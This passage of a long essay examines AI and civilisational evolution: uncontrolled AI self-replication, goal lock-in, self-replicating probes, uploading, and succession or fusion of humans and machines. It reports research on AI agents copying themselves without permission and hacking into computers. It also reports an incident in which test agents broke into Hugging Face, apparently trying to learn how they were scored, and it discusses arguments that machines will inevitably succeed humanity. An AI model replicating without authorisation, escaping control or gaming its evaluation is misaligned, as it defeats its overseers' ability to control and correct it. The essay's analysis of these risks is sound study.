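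This weakens the reassurance in Boudry and Friederich's account. They argue that a self-improving AI would probably plan its own development, so its evolution would not be blind even if people lost control of it. That may be true, and it removes one reason to expect selfishness, but an intelligent search can still move rapidly towards a goal that nobody intended. Lo and Zhao's results show that replacing blind selection with deliberate selection is safe only if the evaluation is right. These results come from a mathematical model with only two actions, so we can't use them to predict how fast real AI systems would change.

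### How close uncontrolled evolution is

In a shorter version of his criticism submitted to PNAS, Boudry argued that the danger was overstated. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thought that current AI was nowhere near it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They based this on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

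In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. He accepts stronger precautions against catastrophic, irreversible risks, but questions whether AI experts are the right people to judge if machines will develop goals like those of evolved animals. The Rio wording is more limited than the reply's rule because it covers only cost-effective measures. Requiring approval before an agent copies itself would cost much less than stopping AI research, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

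The reply also argues that breeding itself can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 30,000 failures over 10 million uses. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by how they looked and behaved, without understanding genetics. But a hidden fault in an AI model, unlike one in a single dog, is present in every copy.

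For uncontrolled evolution to start, AI systems would have to copy themselves without permission. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' success rate in controlled tests of the skills this requires rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions that the tests are simpler than real conditions. Success at separate skills also overstates success at the whole task. If replication took five steps and an agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time, unless it could retry failed steps.

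Müller and colleagues cite newer work in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and other work in which language models broke into vulnerable computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that neither result came from evolution. The results are evidence that one obstacle to ecosystem selection is weakening. For such selection to occur, an agent would also need to keep its copies running, and the copies would need to inherit differences that affect further copying.

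In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. One reader of Boudry's essay called the attack clear evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The attack was a serious failure of control, but many agents acting together are not a lineage. It would be evidence of natural selection only if some agents had passed on differences that made their successors spread more.

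If AI systems did begin to reproduce freely, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to find the rogue systems. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. This is somewhat reassuring, but only while AI systems depend on people for computers and electricity.

Neither the appeal to precaution nor the comparison with parasites tells a regulator when to act. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties of an AI system and the software around it:

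- Replication: whether it can create new instances of itself.
- Inheritance: whether its memories, prompts, code or other changes persist in later versions.
- Variation: whether it can rewrite itself, merge with other models or make new tools.
- Selection: whether rewards, popularity, sales or success at evading controls decide which versions continue.
- Access: whether it can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or other means of acting on the world.

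Rana and Singh also want developers to record each system's ancestry, including its prompts and memory, and to forbid it from acquiring cloud computing or deploying itself without supervision. This is more useful than asking only how capable a model is. But the Darwin Gödel Machine already creates modified agents, preserves their code and selects among them, all under human control. Counting properties would therefore not distinguish breeding from an ecosystem, and Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much.

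One possible measure, taken from the study of epidemics, is the average number of further copies each unauthorised copy produces before someone removes it. If that number were 0.8, 100 escaped copies would lead to about 400 more and then die out. If it were 1.2, the copies would keep multiplying until they ran short of computers or people found a better way to remove them. Even at 0.8, any of those 400 copies could be a variant that spreads faster than people can remove it.

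## Lasting as one civilisation or as many competing copies

A civilisation could try to last for a very long time by acting as one body that foresees and avoids dangers, or by spreading out as many copies and accepting that most will fail. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks calls the first a "single intelligent system" and the second "multiple independent copies". The structure frame suits the first, because one organisation has to keep itself going, while the information frame suits the second, because no particular copy has to survive.

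### The odds for one and for many

Suppose a single civilisation has a 1% chance of collapsing for good each year. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. As with stored files, any constant risk rules out lasting for ever. Eubanks shows that to have any chance of lasting for ever, a civilisation must keep reducing its yearly risk fast enough that the risks for all future years add up to a finite total.

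If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves each century, the first century adds 1 to the sum of the yearly risks (100 years at 0.01), the second adds 0.5, the third 0.25, and so on. The sum is 2, and the chance of lasting for ever is about e⁻², or 13%. If the risk falls more slowly, to a half of its first value in the second century, a third in the third and a quarter in the fourth, the sum grows without limit.

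| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 0.004% | Practically zero | Zero |
| 1%, then a half, a third and a quarter of that in later centuries | 5% | 0.6% | Zero |
| 1%, then halves every century | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Halving the risk every century would be very hard. After 2,000 years, the civilisation in the last row would face a yearly risk of only about 1 in 100 million, which it could hardly achieve without being able to deflect asteroids. But most people wouldn't ask for a civilisation to last for ever. If the risk stopped falling at 1 in a million a year, a civilisation that got that far would last another million years on average.

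Copies can be much more likely to last as a group, even if no single copy becomes safer. Suppose each copy independently leaves two successors with probability 0.6 and none otherwise. One founder's line dies out if the founder leaves no successors, or if it leaves two and both of their lines die out. The probability *q* that the line dies out is therefore given by *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*², which gives *q* = 2/3. Ten founders' lines all die out with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%.

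So there is a better than 98% chance that the ten founders' descendants never die out, although every copy has a 40% chance of leaving nothing. This assumes that they never run out of room and that their fates are independent. If all ten lived on a planet with a 1% yearly chance of destruction, they would be no more likely to last 1,000 years than the single civilisation. Copies must also leave more than one successor each on average. If the probability of leaving two successors were 0.5 or less, every line would eventually die out.

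### What the survivors keep

Eubanks points out that copying helps only if the survival of any copy counts as success, which is true of a data file but not of an original oil painting. A civilisation's copies may also develop different goals. The next table takes the same ten founders and assumes that each successor may permanently lose its parent's goals, and that this doesn't affect how many successors it leaves.

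| Chance that a successor keeps its parent's goals | Chance that all ten lines die out | Chance that the founders' goals disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 80% | 1.7% | 100% |

Each copy leaves 1.2 successors on average, so the number of copies with the original goals grows only if more than five in six successors keep them. This is another form of the error threshold. If 80% keep them, the civilisation will almost certainly continue, but eventually no copy will have the original goals. Even if 99% keep them, only 37% of the copies would still have the original goals after 100 generations. That share would fall faster if other goals helped a copy to leave more successors.

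### Surviving by being smart

Eubanks uses a simple game to compare the two strategies. Each turn is safe, deadly or neutral, and a player must act or wait without knowing which it is. A player that acts on a safe turn gains a year of life, and one that acts on a deadly turn dies. Suppose odd-numbered turns are safe, except for odd multiples of 999, which are deadly. In a varied population, some copies will wait on turn 999 by chance, without needing to understand the rule, and their descendants will replace the copies that died.

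A single player that has acted safely on 499 odd-numbered turns will probably act on turn 999 and die. It can survive only if it has learned about the exception from other evidence, as people learned about asteroid impacts from old craters. Eubanks therefore thinks a single system must spend most of its effort on observation, careful experiments and theory.

To last, a system must also predict its own behaviour. Its parts will wear out and its surroundings will change, so it will have to revise its own rules, perhaps including the rule against destroying itself. Eubanks gives the example of drivers who fall asleep at the wheel because human survival instincts evolved before cars. People who could edit their own brains might correct this, but they could also switch off hunger or pain. To be sure of never dropping its rule against destroying itself, a system would have to check every change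 it might make and every later change that might follow.

Eubanks compares this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Eubanks argues that no general method can determine whether a self-modifying system will eventually destroy itself.

Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular one. For example, if a program starts at zero and only ever adds two, we can prove without running it that it will never reach an odd number. Eubanks accepts this, and mentions engineers who hope to build tools that can settle the question for 99.9% of the programs people write. A cautious system could make only the changes it could prove safe, though it would also reject some useful ones.

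Eubanks also thinks we should lower our estimate of any single system's chances of lasting by Ω, the probability that a randomly generated program will halt. Nobody can compute Ω, and there is no reason to think it measures a civilisation's risk of destroying itself, because a civilisation isn't a randomly generated program.

### Whether a civilisation could fix its goals

If a civilisation could stop its goals from changing, it might spread widely without losing what its founders wanted. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work people can do, would make this possible. "Lock-in" is a state in which an institution's or AI system's goals are fixed for a very long time. Their case for such stability has three parts:

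1. With this kind of AI, people could store a wide range of complex values in digital form.
2. Error correction could keep the stored values accurate for a very long time.
3. Copies in many places could protect them from large accidents.

They conclude that an institution run by such AI could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings would interrupt it. Human institutions drift partly because members die and their successors disagree with them. AI staff wouldn't have to die, and the institution could replace any AI that changed its mind with an earlier copy.

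The argument depends on people first learning to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they choose. If those goals were stored in a file separate from everything else the AI learns, the institution would have to protect only that file. In today's models, however, training changes one set of weights that affects both what a model knows and how it behaves. New learning could therefore alter its goals even if the institution kept a perfect copy of the old weights. The institution could restart the old copy and use it to judge the new one, but the old copy might not understand a world that had changed a great deal.

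Suppose an institution retrains its AI systems once a year, and each retraining has a 1-in-1,000 chance of altering their goals. Without checks, the goals would last about 1,000 years on average. Two independent checks that each catch 99% of the changes would raise this to about 10 million years. But if both checks missed the same 1% of changes, the average would be only about 100,000 years. A blind spot shared by both checks limits how long goals can last, just as a disaster that hits every copy limits how long files can last.

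Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of the blog's case that events this century could shape the future for billions of years. The post describes the blog's main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy", with only some informal notes by Riedel and no detailed technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-In* supplies much of the missing detail, but mostly about what is technically possible, and less about the political question of whether anyone would want to fix an institution's goals for ever and could do so before rivals stopped them.

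### Coordination as a way to stop selection

*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is also mainly about competition between rivals. Bostrom imagines people who spend some of their resources on things they enjoy for their own sake, such as art and friendship, competing with others who put everything into growth. These activities may become rare if they don't help anyone compete. Even consciousness could disappear if unconscious processes did the same work more efficiently.

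A small disadvantage is enough to cause this. If the two groups start with equal resources and the first group's grow 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly, the second group will have about seven times as much after 1,000 years and about 22,000 times as much after 5,000. A yearly tax of about 0.2% on the second group's resources would prevent this, but only if nobody could escape it and it never lapsed.

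Bostrom therefore argues that stopping such evolution requires global coordination. He calls a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* gives world government as one example. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, but they needn't be as rigid or inefficient as large bureaucracies often are.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers other ways to stop competition from leading to a future that almost nobody would have chosen. In his view, a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle stop such competitive pressure. He thinks this kind of pressure brought about the rise of agriculture without anyone choosing it.

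The third possibility suggests that Bostrom's requirement is too strict. If attack were much harder than defence, a slow-growing society could keep its land and customs without a world authority to protect it. But it might still lose the competition for unclaimed resources, so over a very long period it could become a tiny part of a civilisation it had no say in.

A singleton, though, has the weaknesses of Eubanks's single intelligent system. Its settlements might be too far apart for any asteroid to destroy them all, but a disastrous law could harm every one. Making the settlements more independent would improve the odds that some survive, but would also give selection more differences to act on. The singleton might compromise by letting settlements govern and repair themselves while enforcing a few common rules, such as a ban on attacking one another. Whether this worked would depend on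 whether it could enforce those rules quickly enough across settlements many light years apart.

### Copying errors in self-replicating probes

Self-replicating probes are the usual example of a civilisation's copies spreading beyond its control. Such a probe would land on an asteroid or small moon in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and send them to other stars. Earlier studies found that probes could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age. Nobody has found one in our solar system, which is part of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations.

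Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposes that copying errors stop self-replicating probes from getting far. Errors build up in the machinery even if the software is copied perfectly, because a slightly inaccurate machine builds a less accurate one, which builds one that is less accurate still.

In Kowald's toy model, each generation of probes works 95% as well as the last, so after *n* generations a probe has 0.95ⁿ of the original function. The first copy takes 500 years to build, and each later copy takes longer. Copying stops when function drops below 10%. If stars are 5 light years apart and probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, the probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100. They never get beyond about 225 light years.

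The limit depends heavily on the figure of 95%, as the table shows for smaller losses in the same model.

| Function lost per generation | Generations before copying stops | Greatest distance from home |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 45 | 225 light years |
| 1% | About 230 | 1,150 light years |
| 0.1% | About 2,300 | 11,500 light years |
| 0.01% | About 23,000 | 115,000 light years |

The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across. Probes that lost only 0.01% of their function per generation could cross it before they failed, and in this model the journey would take about 60 million years.

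Function doesn't have to decline, either. A cell's ribosomes make the proteins for new ribosomes. Errors could build up in the same way, but ribosomes in living cells are accurate enough for the error rate to settle at a stable level. Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes this accurate, but thinks nobody would have a reason to. Greater accuracy takes more time and equipment, and a probe would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, long after the people who paid for it had died.

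This explains the Fermi paradox only if it is true of every civilisation, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. Kowald also assumes that all probes copy themselves with the same accuracy. If some were more accurate than others, the descendants of the more accurate probes would travel furthest, and selection could improve accuracy as it did in Bourrat's simulations.

Before Kowald's paper, Wiley (2011) argued in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that engineering could prevent harmful mutations. A checksum might be enough to stop a probe with an altered plan from working. Wiley adds that a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, roughly 100,000 times the number of copies needed to put a probe at every star in the galaxy, yet many people never get cancer.

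A checksum protects the plan but can't detect a worn gear. To detect wear, a probe would have to measure its parts against the plan, using gauges that don't deteriorate from copy to copy. It could calibrate the gauges against something that is the same everywhere, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom. Error correction could therefore extend to the machinery, but the probe would need more equipment, which it would also have to copy.

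Durability may be a harder problem. In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a metallurgist suspects that the real limits on such probes are ageing materials and the difficulty of making every part from local supplies. The metallurgist asks whether any material could survive more than 10,000 years in transit, and whether anyone has worked out how to turn asteroid iron into finished machine parts without supplies from Earth. These are a practitioner's questions rather than results, but copying the plan better would not answer them.

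Even if self-replicating probes spread successfully, mutated copies may replace them. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, model a mutation that turns some probes into predators, which use the original probes as raw material. In an earlier model, predators could multiply only by consuming other probes, so the numbers of both rose and fell in cycles. In Chen and colleagues' model, predators can also use asteroids, so they keep multiplying when the originals are scarce. They soon drive the originals to extinction and fill the galaxy themselves.

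Chen and colleagues suggest that designers should not program probes to stop gathering materials if they mutate. This would link a probe's feeding to its ability to recognise its own kind, so a single mutation might produce predators that fed only on the original probes, and the total number of probes would stop growing exponentially. The advice is sensible if the aim is to have as many probes as possible, but a civilisation that wanted its mission to continue would gain nothing from filling the galaxy with probes that had abandoned that mission.

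Eubanks sees a similar dilemma. Probes that can't change may fail in unexpected conditions, while adaptable ones may evolve and come back to compete with their makers. Perhaps no level of adaptability avoids both problems.

### Whether life could go on for ever

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked whether life could continue after the stars burn out. He expected the longest-lived stars to burn out within about 10¹⁴ years. He thought the answer depended partly on whether life and consciousness need the matter they are made of or only its structure. If they need flesh and liquid water, they must stay warm, and any finite store of energy will eventually run out. If structure is enough, life could move into colder and more durable materials.

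By "structure" Dyson meant a pattern of organisation that could exist in different materials, so his hope is closer to the information frame than to the structure frame. His living things would still need a body and energy to run it. He also had to assume that protons never decay, since otherwise all ordinary matter would eventually disappear.

Dyson's argument depends on life growing colder. He assumed that if a living thing's temperature halved, it would think half as fast but use only a quarter of the power. Each thought would take twice as long and use half as much energy. Suppose a civilisation uses one unit of energy for its first million years' worth of thought, then cools enough to use half a unit for the next million years' worth, then a quarter, and so on. It could think for ever on two units. But a very cold body has trouble getting rid of its waste heat, so Dyson proposed that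 life should hibernate for longer and longer periods between bursts of activity.

Dyson assumed that the expansion of the universe would not speed up. In the late 1990s, astronomers found evidence that it is speeding up. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that eternal life is impossible. Accelerating expansion puts distant matter permanently out of reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. It also leaves a faint background of radiation that prevents anything from cooling below a certain temperature.

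That minimum temperature stops the terms of Dyson's series from shrinking indefinitely. Suppose the energy needed for thought stops falling after 20 halvings, when a million years' worth takes about a millionth of a unit. A civilisation that began with three units of energy would still have about one left, enough for roughly a million more periods of the same length, but not for an unlimited number.

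Krauss and Starkman also argued that a finite digital system must stop working at low enough temperatures, even if the universe's expansion weren't accelerating, because it can't change its energy by less than a certain amount. Dyson replied that life could be analog. A cloud of dust grains could hold memories in the distances between the grains and expand as it cooled. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), this reply saves the core of his argument, but his original proposal still fails if accelerated expansion continues. Whether it will continue depends on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) concludes that life eventually ends in most of the models physicists have proposed.

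## What would count as humanity surviving

A civilisation could last for billions of years without any people in it. Dyson's cold clouds of dust might hold memories that began with us, but whether humanity would have survived in them depends on what we think humanity is. Machines might replace people and carry human knowledge forward, people and machines might fuse into a new kind of individual, or human bodies and communities might continue, with each generation raising the next. The information frame suits the first outcome, because a pattern can survive in any medium, and the structure frame suits the third.

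### Whether a copied person survives

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Moravec (1986) imagines a robot surgeon that moves a mind into a computer a little at a time. The surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that behaves the same way, and connects it to the surrounding cells. The patient is awake and can press a button to switch between the neurons and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and starts on the next clump, until the computer does everything the brain did.

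Moravec describes two views of what has happened to the patient. Under "body identity", a person is a particular body, so the operation is a slow death. Under "pattern identity", which he prefers, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compares a person to a sentence, much as Williams did with *Don Quixote*. A sentence is lost only when the last copy is gone and nobody remembers it.

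Unlike a sentence, a person keeps changing. Suppose a machine scans someone and builds two duplicates. Moravec thinks no person is lost if one duplicate is destroyed immediately, because the other can still do everything the original might have done. But if both live for a year first, whoever kills one has murdered a unique human being. Similarly, someone restored from a month-old backup has lost a month.

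Moravec is less clear about a backup that nobody ever runs. He writes that "you are not dead until the last copy is erased", which implies that a person stored on an unused tape is not dead. But he also writes that he survives if the process is preserved, and no process is running on an unused tape. The second standard is more plausible, because a tape that nobody runs has no thoughts or experiences.

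The New Atlantis compares uploading to a voodoo priest trapping a soul in a doll. Moravec partly agrees, saying that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications". But a pattern can move between machines without being a soul, as the text of *Don Quixote* can.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we worry too much about whether a copy would really be us. Suppose surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and both of the people who wake up have your memories, character and plans. They are two people, so they can't both be you, and neither has a better claim to be you. Yet this hardly seems as bad as death, since you would have survived if only one of the transplants had worked. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right psychological connections to you, such as remembering your experiences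 and carrying out your intentions, whether or not that person is you.

These connections can be stronger or weaker, so Parfit's account can also describe gradual change. Moravec expects uploaded people to exchange memories until they "remember mostly other people's experiences". If someone replaced a random 5% of their memories every year, only about 8% of the originals would be left after 50 years. Most of the direct connections would be gone, although nobody would have died at any point.

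A person might also survive without remaining human. Filiss, in *Uploading*, quotes a later remark by Moravec that a mind without a body "could in no sense be considered any longer human", and treats it as refuting pattern identity. But whether someone is the same person is a separate question from whether they are human. If Moravec is right about both pattern identity and the need for a body, uploading could save everyone now alive and still end the human species.

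### Handing the future to machines

Most forecasts of succession don't involve uploading anyone. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) expects machines to design ever smarter machines, which he calls our descendants, and thinks this will free culture from its Darwinian roots. But even he isn't satisfied with leaving successors. He finds it disappointing that they would outdo us, and wants to upload himself so that he can take part.

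Yamakawa and Matsuo, in *Life revolution scenario*, think that it could be enough. They propose that humanity should hand control of technology to a society of digital life forms:

1. They take the universal goal of life to be the "survival of information", which means keeping information in use as well as storing it.
2. Powerful technology is dangerous if its rulers multiply and fight over resources, or if other beings are more intelligent than they are. Both could soon be true of people.
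3. Digital life could avoid these problems. It could design offspring that don't resemble their parents, share designs widely and keep only as many individuals active as it needed.
4. If information about people and other life on Earth lasted as part of this society, life would have achieved its goal.

Yamakawa and Matsuo admit that they assumed the first step. They argue that life is a stable state that keeps itself going through repair and copying, which require information. They accept that this doesn't prove that the survival of information is life's goal, but they know of no better candidate. They also want a goal that all powerful beings could share, so that these beings wouldn't fight. But beings that share such a broad goal could still fight over which information to keep.

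The goal also leaves out much of what people hope to preserve. A love letter would count for less than a repair manual, because Yamakawa and Matsuo are chiefly concerned with information that makes the whole system of life more likely to survive.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton helped develop reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that more intelligent beings will inevitably succeed today's humans. His reasons are that no government or organisation can make the whole world follow one plan, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power in the long run. He allows that these beings could be people whose abilities AI has increased.

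His last step is the least certain, because intelligence is only one source of power, and the cleverest people rarely run countries. But a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more, as it does between people and elephants.

Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks building intelligent machines would be a great success in that effort. He also thinks the universe is moving from beings that reproduce without understanding how they work to beings that design one another. He thinks future AIs may not be replicated at all, so he is not simply defending copied information. He says it is up to us whether we regard them as our offspring or as strangers.

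Patel replied that kinship isn't enough to reassure us, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor, that most people have little influence on the future anyway, and that being here first shouldn't make us feel entitled to control it. But he also said that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession will happen whatever people want, which would leave those who object without a choice. Sutton also has a commercial interest in AI. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

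### A complete record with no living members

Suppose an island community of 3,000 people dies out, but an archive holds a complete record of its culture, including every conversation, song and recipe. The archive also holds the islanders' DNA sequences and a detailed map of every brain. The table compares what would survive in several versions of this story. In the last version, there is no archive, but the islanders' descendants live elsewhere.

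| What remains | Information | The islanders themselves | A living community |
|---|---|---|---|
| The archive alone | All of it | No, unless an unused brain map counts as a person | No |
| An AI system that speaks the language and writes new songs | All of it, some in use | No | Only if machines can be members |
| Running simulations of all 3,000 brains | All of it, much in use | Yes under pattern identity, no under body identity | Yes, if the simulations are people |
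| Children whom outsiders raise using the DNA and recordings | All of it, some in use | No | Yes, but a new one |
| Descendants who have forgotten the language and songs | Genes and perhaps a few habits | No | Yes |

The archive alone is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that humanity survives if its information does, because the record is complete but nobody is singing the songs or visiting a friend. The AI system is an improvement by Yamakawa and Matsuo's standard, because it uses the information. Yet it preserves no islander, because even if it holds every fact about a woman's wedding, it doesn't have her memory of getting married.

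Parfit's account therefore supports uploading much more than it supports succession. But he took some comfort from weaker connections, such as other people remembering him after his death and perhaps acting on his advice. An AI that carried on the islanders' songs and ideas would keep connections of this kind, which are worth something even if no islander survives.

Most people would think the forgetful descendants had lost something important when they lost the language and songs, and the descendants themselves might badly want the archive. This is a problem for the opposite view, that only bodies and communities matter, because on that view the loss would not count against their survival at all.

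Records and communities can also restore each other. For well over a thousand years, almost nobody spoke Hebrew as a first language, but people went on praying and writing in it. In the late nineteenth century, some families began raising their children in it. This revival depended on both the texts and the families.

People also value particular lives, relationships and places. A widow with a perfect recording of her husband has still lost him, and a parent wouldn't exchange a child for a cleverer one. If information were all that mattered, nobody would have a reason to prefer one exact copy to another.

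A defender of succession can point out that children already replace their parents and often have different values. But children grow up among the people they will replace, who teach them, argue with them and eventually rely on them. This is a social version of the material overlap that Griesemer requires for reproduction. Machines that lived among people for generations might develop a similar relationship with us, but a factory that started up after the last person had died could not.

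Human bodies and communities could also survive while people lost control over their own future. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay that defends succession, reports Elon Musk's estimate that at least 99% of future intelligence will be digital. People could still raise children in such a world, but only if the machines left them enough land and energy.

### Fusion into a new kind of individual

In the fusion that Gillings and colleagues describe, people and computers become parts of a superorganism, a society so integrated that it works like a single body. *Human societal development* explains the usual comparison with ants. An ant colony is arguably one individual, and the ants are like cells that can walk. But an ant colony produces new colonies, whereas human society as a whole has no offspring.

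The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg compare the fusion of humans and AI to the origin of complex cells. In the opening of *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), reproduced by Bownds (2025), they imagine an AI system spread across the world that has no offspring but works as a unit. Economic and other pressures would favour systems that last and help people coordinate. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people might eventually supply reproduction and energy while AI acted as the information centre. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in our growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

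Like Gillings and colleagues' examples of fusion, these signs show only dependence. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that a new individual could form only if children also inherited the interactions between people and AI that affect their success. He thinks society could impose this inheritance from outside, as a scaffold holds up a building until it can stand alone.

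Rainey illustrates the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one red and one green. An equal mixture looks yellow. The researchers put mixtures into 60 small wells, and every two days they chose the 30 yellowest and used each to start two new mixtures. After 35 rounds, the selected mixtures still contained both strains. When the researchers chose mixtures at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over. Selection among pairs can therefore keep two partners together when one would otherwise displace the other. Rainey expects that continued selection would lead the bacteria to evolve their own ways of staying together, but this experiment doesn't show that.

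Rainey imagines a human society in which everyone must carry an AI device, and each child receives a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Families with more successful combinations of person and device would leave more descendants, and people and devices would become more dependent on each other. He thinks such a transition could start soon, and worries that someone might engineer it for bad purposes.

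It could start soon but would probably take a long time. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, whereas 35 human generations take about 1,000 years. AI products change completely within a few years, so a child might inherit little of what made the parents successful. The society would also have to enforce its rule for centuries, which would itself require a kind of lock-in.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets out three routes to fusion. "Autogenic" means the new component comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from people, instead of joining from outside.

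| Route | What happens | What a new individual would require | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that lasts without reproducing | Developers keep updating AI systems, which affect which people do well | People and AI would have to reproduce as a unit | Large language models broadly fit the description, but no such unit reproduces |
| AI that reproduces | AI lineages evolve independently, then form partnerships with people | Both partners' success would have to depend on the partnership, with some way to control cheating | No established AI lineages reproduce without human support |
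| AI that children inherit | Each child receives an AI system based on the parents' systems | A stable rule of inheritance, and differences between families' systems that affect success | Parents sometimes pass on devices, accounts and data, but no general rule exists |

Rainey regards the third route as the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The first would change human evolution without creating a new individual, because the combination of people and AI doesn't produce offspring. But someone who measures fitness by persistence, as Bouchard does, could already count a lasting human-AI system as an individual.

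Something that begins inside an organism can also become an independent rival. Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial cancer that began in one animal and now spreads between animals as a lineage of its own. Rainey mentions a more favourable possibility from experiments on microbes, in which cells that exploited a group could come to act as its reproductive cells. His paper sets out what we would need to find to recognise a human-AI transition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper does not predict one.

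Companies may offer a faster route, because AI could let them reproduce. Rainey suggests that an AI system could store a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods. Someone could then copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and produce a similar firm. Competition would favour the firms that copied themselves best, and these firms would tend to keep employees who complied with the AI. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* also considers organisations of people and AI that replicate.

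A fast-food chain already does some of this with a printed manual. But its employees can have children whether or not the chain opens another branch. Selection among such firms could change who gets hired and how people behave at work without tying human reproduction to the firm in the way a body ties its cells' reproduction to its own.

Hochberg says that a human-AI transition would not necessarily be threatening, because many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of organisation. That stability may be less reassuring to someone who cares about the people within the combined system than to someone who cares about the system as a whole. Rainey warns that selection on the combination would favour whichever part was better at control, even if people had created the AI. People could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Fusion would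 preserve more than an archive does, because human bodies would still exist and have children, but it might end the independence of human communities.

### Whether the combination would have a mind

Even if people and AI did become an evolutionary individual, they might not form one mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats these as separate questions, since many groups evolve together without thinking as a unit. Shi describes five levels of integration:

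- Instrumental use: someone uses AI for a task, and could stop without changing how they normally think.
- Cognitive scaffolding: AI organises or retrieves information, but the person still sets the goals and judges the results.
- Recurrent coupling: the person and the AI regularly respond to each other, and the routine lasts.
- Partial integration: what both do next depends on a shared history, as when a long-running agent keeps records of past work.
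- Full integration: the person and the AI jointly maintain memories of events, use them in many kinds of thinking and revise them in the light of the person's goals.

Shi considers the second level common today, the third emerging, and the fifth "not established". Relying heavily on AI is not enough to reach the fifth level. For example, someone may be lost without a navigation app, but the app is still an outside aid.

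Shi also suggests how researchers could test for stronger integration. Suppose a woman corrects an AI's record of a family argument, and the corrected record later changes how she remembers it. If the shared memory then affects her plans and feelings as well as the AI's later work, that would be some evidence of a combined mind. But a diary can also change how its owner remembers an argument, so researchers would have to show that the AI did more than a diary.

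Shi's standard requires the evidence for full integration to include ways of correcting errors that preserve human control. That is a sensible aim for designers, but it doesn't seem necessary for a shared mind. If the AI component took control, the result might be a single mind that no human controlled, and Rainey's comparison with mitochondria should make us worry about this possibility. Whether the human partner had survived would depend, in Parfit's terms, on how much of that person's memory, character and intentions the combined mind still had.

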